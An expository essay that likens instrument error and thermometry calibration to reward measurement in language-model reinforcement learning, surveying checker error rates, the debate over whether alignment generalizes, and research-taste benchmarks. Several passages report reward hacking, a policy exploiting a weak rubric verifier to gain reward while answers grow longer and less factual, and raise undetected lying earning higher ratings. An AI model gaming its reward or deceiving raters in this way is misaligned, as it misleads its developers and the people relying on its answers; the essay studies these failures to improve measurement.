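# Instrument error and theory-laden observation in science as an analogy for reward measurement

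## Why a training reward can be compared with a scientific reading

Scientists learn about the world through instruments, which can make errors. A thermometer's reading can be wrong because it hangs in the sun or because its maker printed the scale a degree too high. Scientists cope with such errors by calibrating instruments, repeating measurements and comparing instruments that work on different principles. Reinforcement learning, a method that developers use to turn a language model into a helpful assistant or a capable programmer, also relies on a number, called a reward. The reward can be wrong too, because it comes from a program, another model or a person, and all of these make mistakes. How closely rewards resemble instrument readings matters to a dispute about whether the world corrects an advanced AI's beliefs more reliably than people can correct its values.

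### From outputs to rewards to a changed policy

A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece with some probability. Researchers call the model a policy when they think of it as a rule for choosing outputs. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy receives a new prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several answers, which differ because its choices are partly random. A checker gives each answer a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that answers with high rewards become slightly more probable and answers with low rewards slightly less. The reward is the algorithm's only information about the quality of an answer.

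Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give the arithmetic for a widely used version of the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, each answer gets a reward of 0 or 1, and the algorithm computes for each an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

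Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the checker accepts two answers out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected answer about −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

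Rewards have three common sources. The first is an executed check, in which a program compares the final answer with an answer key, runs the submitted code against tests, or passes a formal proof to proof-checking software such as Lean. The second is a model judge, another language model that reads the output and grades it, often against a reference answer or a list of criteria. The third is human ratings, which developers use for questions like which of two poems is better. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". Developers rarely use people's ratings directly as the reward. They usually fit a reward model to a collection of human preferences and then use that model to train the language model, as *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) outlines. The reward therefore depends on two instruments, the rater and a model that imitates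 the rater, and it contains the errors of both.

### Readings, targets and two kinds of error

An instrument, in the broad sense used here, is anything that turns a state of the world into a reading. For a bathroom scale, the target quantity, which is what the scale is supposed to measure, is a person's weight, and the reading is the number on the display. Suppose that number varies by a few hundred grams between weighings, depending on how the person stands. This variation is random error. Because it is independent from one reading to the next, the highs and lows tend to cancel when readings are averaged. Averaging n readings reduces the typical random error by a factor of √n, so averaging sixteen weighings reduces it to a quarter of that of a single weighing.

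Now suppose the scale also reads two kilograms too high whenever it stands on carpet. This error is systematic, meaning that it depends on some feature of the case (here the floor) and averaging does not remove it. The average of a thousand weighings on the carpet would be very steady but still two kilograms too high.

Rewards go wrong in the same two ways. The target quantity is the intended reward, the one an error-free instrument would give for what the designers want, but the policy is trained only on the reading. Gupta and Joshi's simplest example is a checker that compares strings of characters and so rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Suppose that, of eight answers to such a question, two are "1/2", two are "0.5" and four are wrong. With intended rewards, all four correct answers would have an advantage of +1. With the checker's rewards, the two "0.5" answers get −0.58, the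 same as the wrong ones. More samples don't help, since the checker rejects "0.5" every time. The policy learns a habit of writing fractions, which does no harm here but has nothing to do with mathematics.

A random error is different because it doesn't depend on what the answer says. If a grading server times out at random on one answer in fifty, some correct answers count as failures, but no way of writing them is penalised more than another. Training still favours correct answers, only a little more weakly than it should. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is limited.

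The choice of instrument matters a good deal. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi report, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker gave 10.4% false negatives (correct answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted). A language-model judge on the same set gave 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Training a policy on one of these instead of the other would mean training it on a different quantity.

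### The argument that reality "hits back"

Researchers distinguish a system's capabilities, what it is able to do, from its alignment, whether it pursues what its developers intend. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that contact with the world corrects errors in capabilities more reliably than errors in alignment. If a system has a wrong belief, he wrote, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions" (quoted in Byrnes 2025, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, which reviews the debate). The failed prediction raises the loss, a number for how badly the prediction missed, and training uses the loss to correct the belief. Wrong values need not cause any such failure. A system may behave well on every case its developers test while wanting something they would hate, and still forecast the weather and design bridges as well as a system with good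 values.

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He compares good capabilities to a well that learning systems slide into. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so almost any demanding task draws a system toward general competence. That competence could serve many different objectives, and Soares sees no similar well that would draw a system toward the objective its developers intended. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, and it did so by giving them appetites such as hunger and the desire for sex. Their descendants learned to reason abstractly, which let them reach the Moon but also invent condoms, which satisfy the desire for sex without passing on genes. Soares doesn't count a language model's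 good answers to moral questions as much evidence against him. He admits that, on his view, most of the early evidence has already arrived, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late.

Byrnes draws on Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope for the opposing view, that alignment may generalize further than capabilities. People generally find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against anyone making one. So if developers can give a system human preferences, those preferences already cover many things that nobody yet knows how to do, and the system can always ask when in doubt. Pope also rejects the analogy with evolution. His *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the sudden human leap to causes peculiar to evolution. According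 to Byrnes, one of these causes is that humans pass ideas to one another far faster than any other animal does, an advantage language models have had from the start.

Another, blunter reply to Yudkowsky is that developers choose what the loss penalizes. If they mark a model down each time they catch it lying, training discourages lying just as it discourages bad arithmetic. But the penalty applies only to lies that a rater detects, and an undetected lie may even earn a better rating than the truth.

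Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. Optimists tend to picture people involved at nearly every step, which is how people mostly used these models when he wrote. Pessimists picture a system that develops new ideas on its own for long stretches and so meets options nobody considered during training. He is mostly pessimistic himself. The dispute is still open, and people who think well of current models aren't always optimists. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but said he was still very worried about future ones.

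### Both signals arrive as readings

Byrnes, giving the sharpest version of the pessimists' contrast, says that the universe provides "infinite perfect ground truth" about which claims are true and which plans work, and that nothing like it exists for what is good. This may be right about what is good, but the ground truth about claims and plans is not perfect, or at least it doesn't reach anyone trying to learn from it in perfect form.

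Perfect ground truth exists in some cases. A correctly written program that detects checkmate is always right, because the rules of chess fully define checkmate. The program computes exactly the target quantity, but that stops being true once anyone wants more from the check. Lean, which Byrnes uses as an example of perfect judgment, certifies only that a proof establishes a certain formal statement, as Gupta and Joshi point out. The statement often fails to express the problem someone had in mind. An audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, among them vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove.

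Outside mathematics the gap is wider. When a physicist's prediction fails, the number on a display differs from the number on paper. Either the theory or the instrument may be at fault (philosophers discuss this as the Duhem–Quine thesis), and even reading the display takes some theory. A bridge designed on a false belief about steel will fall whether or not anyone is reading a gauge, as a defender of Yudkowsky could point out. But the designer learns from the collapse only by observing it and tracing it to the steel, when the wind or the welds might have been to blame. Similarly, an AI system in training learns only from what enters the loss. When a language model first learns to predict text, the loss compares its predictions with what people wrote, so where the text is false, training favours the false prediction.

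Fallible readings correct both beliefs and values, so the difference between the two can't be that one has a perfect signal and the other an imperfect one. The pessimists could still be right, but their claim has to be about whether anything reveals the error after a reading goes wrong, and whether the correction then goes in the right direction.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay from the company Goodfire AI, makes the pessimistic case roughly as follows. Labels contain errors and training environments contain bugs, so models trained on them acquire flaws. Suppose faulty data has taught a model that answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with the digit 2. When the model later relies on this to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the results conflict with other things it knows, or the simulation performs badly. Because the model wants the simulation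 to work, it tracks down the mistake. Now suppose faulty ratings have taught a model to value seeming nice and, where it can, making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but whether it then tries to remove it depends on what else it currently values, and there is no equivalent of the failed simulation to prompt a correction.

This is a stronger argument than the one from perfect ground truth. In measurement terms, the argument is that many different instruments eventually test a false belief, while very few test a wrong value, and the trainers had to build all of those on purpose. The essay allows that a model might want to have the values its trainers intended, but the trainers would first have to instil that desire using the same fallible ratings.

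It may still be possible to correct values even though no instrument measures them. Byrnes distinguishes judging ideas by new external evidence from judging them by discernment, a sense of whether they are plausible and consistent with one another and with what people already know. Mathematicians built modern mathematics largely by discernment, without proof-checking software. Byrnes also considers the objection that fields without plentiful ground truth, such as moral philosophy, are a mess and have made no progress in fifty years. He replies that the objection has some truth to it but is much too strong.

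### Where the correcting happens

Scientists have fairly settled practices for finding errors when any single reading could be wrong. They decide what quantity they want to measure, sometimes before any standard exists to check against. They calibrate each instrument by finding out how its readings relate to that quantity and correcting for the difference. They repeat measurements and cross-check them with instruments unlikely to share the same fault. They blind observers so that a favoured theory is less likely to influence what they record. When theory and result still conflict, they look for evidence about which to give up. Reward measurement adds a difficulty that hardly ever arises with a thermometer. The policy being measured changes in response to its rewards and can learn to produce outputs that the instrument scores too highly.

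These practices take place at different points in the making of a model, and some hardly take place at all. Some can run inside training, such as a method in Gupta and Joshi's survey that sends about a tenth of a rule-based checker's rejections to a second, small checker, uses the results to estimate how often the rule is wrong, and corrects the updates accordingly while training continues. Engineers make other corrections. In one case, researchers audited a set of leaky code tests and removed about half of the wrongly given reward by repairing the 18 worst suites. Hardly anyone checks how error rates change during training. Almost all the rates in the survey come from fixed collections of outputs, although a policy's outputs shift as it learns.

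The difference between training and engineers matters because the dispute is about whether people can correct a system's values, and engineers are people. When a faulty reward is discovered only because an engineer noticed something odd, whatever the engineer was looking at is another instrument with its own errors. A fault that neither the checker nor the engineer detects stays in the model.

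## Fixing what is to be measured when there is no standard to check against

The people who built the first thermometers had no better thermometer to check them against. Designers of many rewards have the same problem, because nobody has a trusted way to measure the quality of a medical answer or the promise of a research idea. The history of thermometry is worth examining in detail because scientists eventually solved this problem for temperature.

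### The problem of nomic measurement

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" comes from the Greek word for law). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, gives the problem in four steps. Scientists want to know a quantity X, here temperature. They can't observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. To do that, they need a law, X = f(Y), that gives the temperature for each height. But to test the law they would have to compare heights with temperatures, and the only temperatures they have are those they calculated by assuming it.

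The usual way of making a thermometer relies on an assumption of this kind. The maker marks the liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. The equal parts are right only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. Thermometers made this way all agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked them that way, but they disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. At most one of these can be right, and we can't tell which from the readings alone.

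Even the two fixed points were hard to establish. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts that when the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Air pressure explained part of this, but how the water boiled seemed to matter too. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually found steam more reliable than the water and used saturated steam at standard atmospheric pressure as the fixed point.

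### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc also proposed a way to produce a known temperature without trusting any thermometer. Mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing point and at the boiling point should give a temperature exactly halfway between them, and other proportions should give other known temperatures. A good thermometer would show the calculated values. De Luc published his results in 1772, using a scale from 0 to 80. Where the calculated value was 40, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc took this as clear evidence that mercury was the best of these liquids.

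The calculation works only if water's specific heat is constant, meaning that water takes the same heat to warm by one degree whether it is cold or hot. If cold water needs more heat per degree than hot water, the cold half warms by fewer degrees than the hot half cools, the mixture settles below the midpoint, and mercury's reading of 38.6 might be right. To find out, De Luc would have had to measure how much heat raises water by one degree at different temperatures, which required a thermometer whose degrees he already knew to be equal.

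Theories of heat didn't help. The leading ones attributed heat to a material substance called caloric, but their proponents disagreed about which way to correct De Luc's figures. John Dalton argued in 1808 that water shrinks when hot and cold portions mix, which reduces its capacity for caloric, so the mixture must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy had argued in 1803, from a different version of the theory, that it must be cooler. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived from caloric theory that air expands evenly with temperature, which would have decided the matter in favour of air thermometers. But his derivation depended on caloric theory, which physicists later abandoned.

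### Regnault's comparability test

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault gave up trying to prove that any thermometer was accurate. He instead tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, a property he called comparability. This test requires no theory of heat. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, mercury thermometers can't all be giving the true temperature.

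Mercury thermometers failed to agree with one another. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 and one made with another kind read 354.0, because the glass expands as well as the mercury, and different glasses expand differently. Air thermometers agreed far more closely. Regnault filled two with air at different densities, so that at 0°C the pressure was about 763 millimetres of mercury in one and 583 in the other. Up to about 340°C, the readings he reported never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

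Regnault had good grounds for dropping mercury at high temperatures, but he hadn't shown that air thermometers were correct. Suppose someone relabels every air thermometer, replacing each reading t with t²/100. The fixed points stay at 0 and 100, the old 50 becomes 25, and two thermometers that gave the same reading before still do. Agreement between instruments can't establish which law f is correct, because it survives any relabelling they all share. Air's success also didn't extend to gases in general. When Regnault compared an air thermometer with one containing a different gas, their readings differed by 2.95 degrees at about 320°C.

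The test also assumes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, and that people accept it because they can't regard anything that violates it as real. Regnault was also somewhat lucky that comparability let him choose a thermometer, because several types could each have passed the test while disagreeing with one another.

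### Epistemic iteration

Regnault needed to know the temperature of some thin tubes in his air thermometer, and he measured it with mercury thermometers, the type he had discredited. This was reasonable because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly changed the result, and because mercury and air thermometers agree well up to 100°C and a little beyond. Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. Scientists start from an inherited standard they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original.

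People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that liquids swell when things feel hotter, and they built devices that displayed the swelling. The readings sometimes conflicted with touch. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) gives the example of caves, which feel warmer in winter but measure warmer in summer. Although touch had been their original reason for trusting the devices, people came to trust the devices over touch because the readings were more consistent across places and observers.

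More slides in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* follow the same process at the cold end of the scale. Johann Gmelin, travelling in Siberia in the 1730s, recorded −120°F because the mercury in his thermometer had frozen. To find mercury's freezing point, Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury contracts regularly all the way down to that point, which nobody had proved. In 1837 Claude Pouillet tried other kinds of instruments. A thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a junction of two metals, gave a freezing point of −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. Pouillet had no more proof for any one of these instruments than Cavendish had for mercury, but he was confident in the result because the instruments agreed.

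### A wrong verdict and a wrong criterion

When a reward is wrong, the fault may lie in the verdict or in the criterion. A verifier error is a wrong verdict on the stated criterion, as when a checker that should accept any number equal to one half rejects "0.5". In a specification error, the verdict is right, but the criterion isn't what the designers wanted. A more accurate verifier won't fix a specification error, just as a more accurate bathroom scale won't make weight a good measure of health.

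Specification errors are a particular danger where no answer key exists. For medical questions or scientific explanations, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A verifier, itself a language model, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the verifier marks the first and third as met, the reward is 0.7. A rubric can also list faults, and an answer earns a fault's weight by avoiding it.

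Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used an experiment to separate the two kinds of error. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on thousands of medical and scientific questions, using a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. To detect verifier errors, they gave the same answers and rubrics to a panel of three more capable models from different companies, whose scores were not used in training. Because the answers and rubrics were identical, any gap between the verifier's scores and the panel's had to come from differences in their verdicts.

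Under the weak verifier, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the verifier's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak verifier but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Many of the mistakes were simple, such as accepting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements or crediting a claim the answer never made. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

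To look for specification errors, the researchers had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, both with the rubric and without it. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models judged both times, so a difference in the judges' capability can't explain the reversal.

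On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers had improved by about one point in completeness but had lost 2.91 points in conciseness, 1.10 in relevance and 0.85 in factual correctness. This was probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and under 9% went to whether the content was true or free of unwanted material. The author of a rubric can list the facts that belong in a good answer but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the losses went away.

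The stronger verifier reduced the harm. On medical questions, overall quality, as judged without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points under the weaker verifier and 0.95 under the stronger one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger verifier removed the part of the loss that came from wrong verdicts, but even in its science run, the best of the four, the trained model won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons with the original.

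Gupta and Joshi describe other studies in which the content of the rubric affected the results. In one, policies trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 35.9 for policies trained with rubrics written from a reference answer. In another, incomplete rubrics lowered scores gradually, while negating the rubrics' criteria lowered them from 23.4 to 2.9. A third found that a judge using checklists trained better policies than specialized reward models did, although its verdicts were less accurate on a standard test.

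Specification errors are also harder to notice from inside training. Mahmoud and colleagues devised a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy absorbs the rubric, and under the weak verifier they stopped converging at roughly the point where the panel's scores peaked. This signal can warn developers that the policy is no longer learning the rubric from a verifier, but it can't detect a bad rubric because it uses the rubric as its standard of comparison.

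All of this assumes that the judges without a rubric came closer to what the designers wanted. Those judges are instruments too, and a bias toward short answers would explain part of their preference, though it would less easily explain the lower marks for factual correctness or the growing number of false claims. The researchers compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria, which doesn't establish how good its overall preferences are. The rubric-free verdict is therefore like a second thermometer that gives a different reading from the first. The difference is a good reason for a step of epistemic iteration, in which the designers revise the rubric, perhaps by adding criteria for what to avoid, as the researchers suggest, and then see whether the difference shrinks.

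### When expert agreement is the only standard

Sometimes expert opinion is the only thing to consult. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can look up which of two proposals is better, so the test counts an answer as correct if it matches an experienced researcher's preference.

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then ran a comparability test with the researchers as the instruments, checking each one's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair, who had not been part of that discussion.

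Before discussion, the preferences matched 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. It rose to 68% only for preferences that researchers had discussed and then marked as strongly confident. It reached 83% when the two proposals' scores also differed by at least two points, but fewer than twenty comparisons met all these conditions. The finished benchmark has 92 pairs that passed filters of this kind, and Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on them at 77%. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time. The others ranged down to 41%, and none of them did clearly better than guessing.

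Regnault kept a type of thermometer if thermometers of that type agreed with each other across the whole range he could test, whereas Baig and colleagues kept the cases on which their raters were most likely to agree. Their choice is sensible for a benchmark, which needs questions with clear answers, but it means the 77% applies only to cases selected in this way. Similarly, mercury and alcohol thermometers look comparable to someone who uses them only near 0 and 100 degrees, even though they disagree in between.

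The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In about a third of cases, someone had misread the proposal, both had found it confusing, or one didn't know of relevant earlier work. These are instrument errors, which a conversation can correct. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, which later experiments might settle. But in 21% of cases, the researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. They disagreed about what makes a proposal good, so they were not trying to measure the same quantity.

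The raters' schedule also allowed only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the raters or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. More time might raise agreement by removing misreadings, but it would do less to resolve differences in what people value.

### Agreement and shared habits

Agreement well above chance shows that the researchers were responding to something in common. That could be the quality of the proposals or a taste picked up by working in the same places, since all ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. Agreement also rose with the size of the score gap, as it would if the researchers were noisy instruments measuring quality, but a shared fondness for a certain style of proposal would produce the same pattern.

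When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier preferences, some models scored better, but their written justifications often relied on shortcuts such as which techniques particular researchers liked. A model that learned these habitual preferences thoroughly could score highly on a test like this without knowing anything about which research is worth doing.

The history of thermometry gives some support for trusting methods that agree with one another. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His conversion to ordinary degrees put the melting point of silver at 4,717°F. His critics preferred other methods, such as measuring the expansion of platinum or the amount of ice that a hot object melts. According to Chang, as quoted in the NYU slides, each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's scale,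 and their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Most of their values for silver lay between about 1,680 and 2,240°F, much closer than Wedgwood's to the modern value of about 1,760°F.

Wedgwood's critics, however, were comparing different physical processes, which were unlikely to share a fault. Isaac uses this kind of independence to answer Chang, who denies that progress in measurement means getting closer to the truth, because nobody can reach nature independently of theories and instruments to make the comparison. Isaac replies that when procedures based on different theories converge on the same number, with increasing precision, they must be registering some stable feature of the world. Preferences between research proposals don't meet his conditions, because they only rank the proposals, which he doesn't count as measurement, and the people who express them share much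 of their training. Language-model judges also tend to share errors, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

A better test would be whether the existing ways of measuring research taste agree. *TastyBench* equates taste with predicting how quickly a paper will gather citations, though its developers suspect this is a flawed proxy. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores a model by how closely its proposals, taken as a set, resemble the work of a human research community. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the experimental research taste of AI systems with that of human experts. The physicist Percy Bridgman held that each measuring procedure defines its own concept, and on his view these benchmarks measure different things under one name. Models did poorly when judged by citations, by resemblance to a community and by expert preference,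 but this is weak evidence against his view, since a model could also fail three unrelated tests.

Resemblance to a community is the measure most open to the criticism that it rewards habit, since an original idea would count against a model. *IdeaTaste* examined this by having experts review proposals without knowing who had written them. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the worst reviews, which suggests that they were weak and not merely unfamiliar. Still, experts in a field are likely to share its habits. Experimental results are a better safeguard against shared taste, because an experiment can fail even if every expert liked the proposal. But results are often unavailable for the research that Baig and colleagues had in mind, much of which concerns the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet.

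## Calibrating an instrument and correcting for its errors

Once scientists had a thermometer they trusted, they could use it to correct worse ones. Developers can calibrate a reward in the same way, and for a checker that only accepts or rejects, the arithmetic takes a few lines. It is harder to know how long the calibration stays valid as the policy changes.

### From readings to values

In *Calibration*, Tal (2017) describes calibration as building and testing a model of the measuring process. The model connects an instrument's reading, called an indication, to an outcome, which is a claim about the object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives an example of an outcome: an object has a mass of 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. Getting from an indication to an outcome requires assumptions about the instrument, its surroundings and the noise, so the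 same indication can support different outcomes. For example, a metal measuring rod expands when it is warm, so a physicist who allows for this will get a slightly different length from the same marks than one who doesn't.

Suppose someone wants to calibrate a cheap thermometer. They start with reference cases, whose values they know from elsewhere, such as melting ice at 0°C and steam at 100°C. The thermometer reads 2 in the ice and 97 in the steam. They then need an error model, and the simplest is a straight line:

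reading = 2 + 0.95 × temperature

Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, calls a rule of this kind a calibration function. It runs from the target quantity to the reading, and the correction runs it backwards:

temperature = (reading − 2) / 0.95

A reading of 59 therefore means 60°C. The correction is itself uncertain, because any mistake in the two reference readings carries over into every corrected value. It also may not hold below 0°C or above 100°C, where nobody has tested this thermometer, and even between those points the straight line is an assumption. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) particularly emphasizes the conditions under which a calibration is valid.

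A thermometer can be calibrated only against reference cases that concern the same quantity. Jalloh, following Tal, lists this first among three conditions for calibrating one instrument against another. The experimenter must also correct each instrument for its known systematic errors, and the corrected results must agree within the stated limits. Tal argues that nobody can establish any of the three without relying on the other two. If two thermometers disagree, for instance, the experimenter can treat the difference as an error only by assuming that both measure temperature.

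### Calibrating a reward

A checker that gives a reward of 1 or 0 has two error rates. Let a be its false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate. Let s be the true success rate, the share of the policy's outputs that are correct. The checker accepts a share 1 − b of the correct outputs and a share a of the wrong ones, so the mean reward is

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + (1 − a − b)s = a + Js

where J = 1 − a − b. This is a straight line like the thermometer's. Wrong outputs play the part of the ice, with an average reading of a where it should be 0, and correct outputs play the part of the steam, with an average of 1 − b where it should be 1. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, and negative for one that prefers wrong outputs.

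Suppose a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and s = 0.4. Then J = 0.7, and the mean reward is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48, which overestimates the success rate by eight percentage points.

The correction replaces each reading r with (r − a)/J. An accepted output gets 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7, or about −0.29. The checker accepts a correct output nine times in ten, so the average for correct outputs is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. It accepts a wrong output two times in ten, so the average for wrong outputs is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, although it is still wrong for any single output, because the true reward can only be 0 or 1.

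The result is only as accurate as the estimates of a and b. Suppose the developers estimated a by labelling 100 wrong outputs, of which the checker had accepted 20. In another sample of 100, it could easily have accepted 16 or 24, and the same mean reward of 0.48 would then imply a true success rate of 0.43 or 0.36. Dividing by J also magnifies noise. The corrected rewards for accepted and rejected outputs differ by 1.4 when J is 0.7 and by 10 when J is 0.1.

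### Which way checkers err

Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for many kinds of checker. The table lists some of them, with J calculated from the two rates. The test sets differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Checker | Tested on | False positives | False negatives | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
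| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Answers including artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak rubric judge | Medical questions | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak rubric judge | Science questions | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

Rules that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because they recognise only the forms their programmers thought of. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, where a correct answer can take many more forms, they accept just 35% to 58%. Rules can also accept wrong answers. One configuration of a mathematics checker accepts any answer that is off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or larger.

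Test suites for code tend to accept some wrong programs, because a test catches only the faults it checks for. When researchers increased the number of tests eighty-fold for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. The original tests for another set, MBPP, accepted 15.3% of sampled programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, however, only about half of those programs were wrong, and the extended suite had also made mistakes.

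It also matters who wrote the tests. In one audit, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a similar fault in a program that checked interactive teaching pages. The program recognised a page's controls only if they had slider-style names, so it rejected valid pages that used menus or checkboxes. The CogEvol team later readmitted 4,412 of these pages.

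Language-model judges usually accept too much, as three of the rows above show. AceMath-7B-RM is also a model, but it errs by rejecting too much, and its J on MATH-500 is slightly higher than the language-model judge's. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model.

### What uncorrected errors do to training

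J also predicts what happens to a policy trained on the uncorrected reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt. They assumed the checker's errors are random, so a and b are the same for every answer of a given correctness.

Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to some prompt. A correct answer has an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one an average of a, so the gap is J. The algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, which turns the gap in average advantage into J/σ. The update pushes the policy toward correct answers in proportion to this gap and to p(1 − p), since the policy has little to learn from answers that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A second factor of p(1 − p) comes from converting the push, which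 acts on the model's internal scores, into a change in probability. With η for the learning rate, the result is

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive while p lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer and the policy learns. If J is zero, training has no direction, and the policy drifts randomly depending on which answers are sampled. If J is negative, wrong answers become more common until they dominate, and accuracy collapses.

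In the example with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the gap in average advantage is about 1.40, compared with 2.04 for a perfect checker, so the policy learns about two-thirds as fast. But p still approaches zero. Rad and colleagues say that noise changes the "rate" of learning but not its "fate". The policy must give a correct answer at least occasionally, since the algorithm can only reinforce answers it samples.

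They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. A test suite judged each program, and they randomly flipped the suite's verdicts with chosen probabilities. They trained for 1,410 steps with eight answers per problem, repeated each setting five times, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of those 594 problems on the first attempt.

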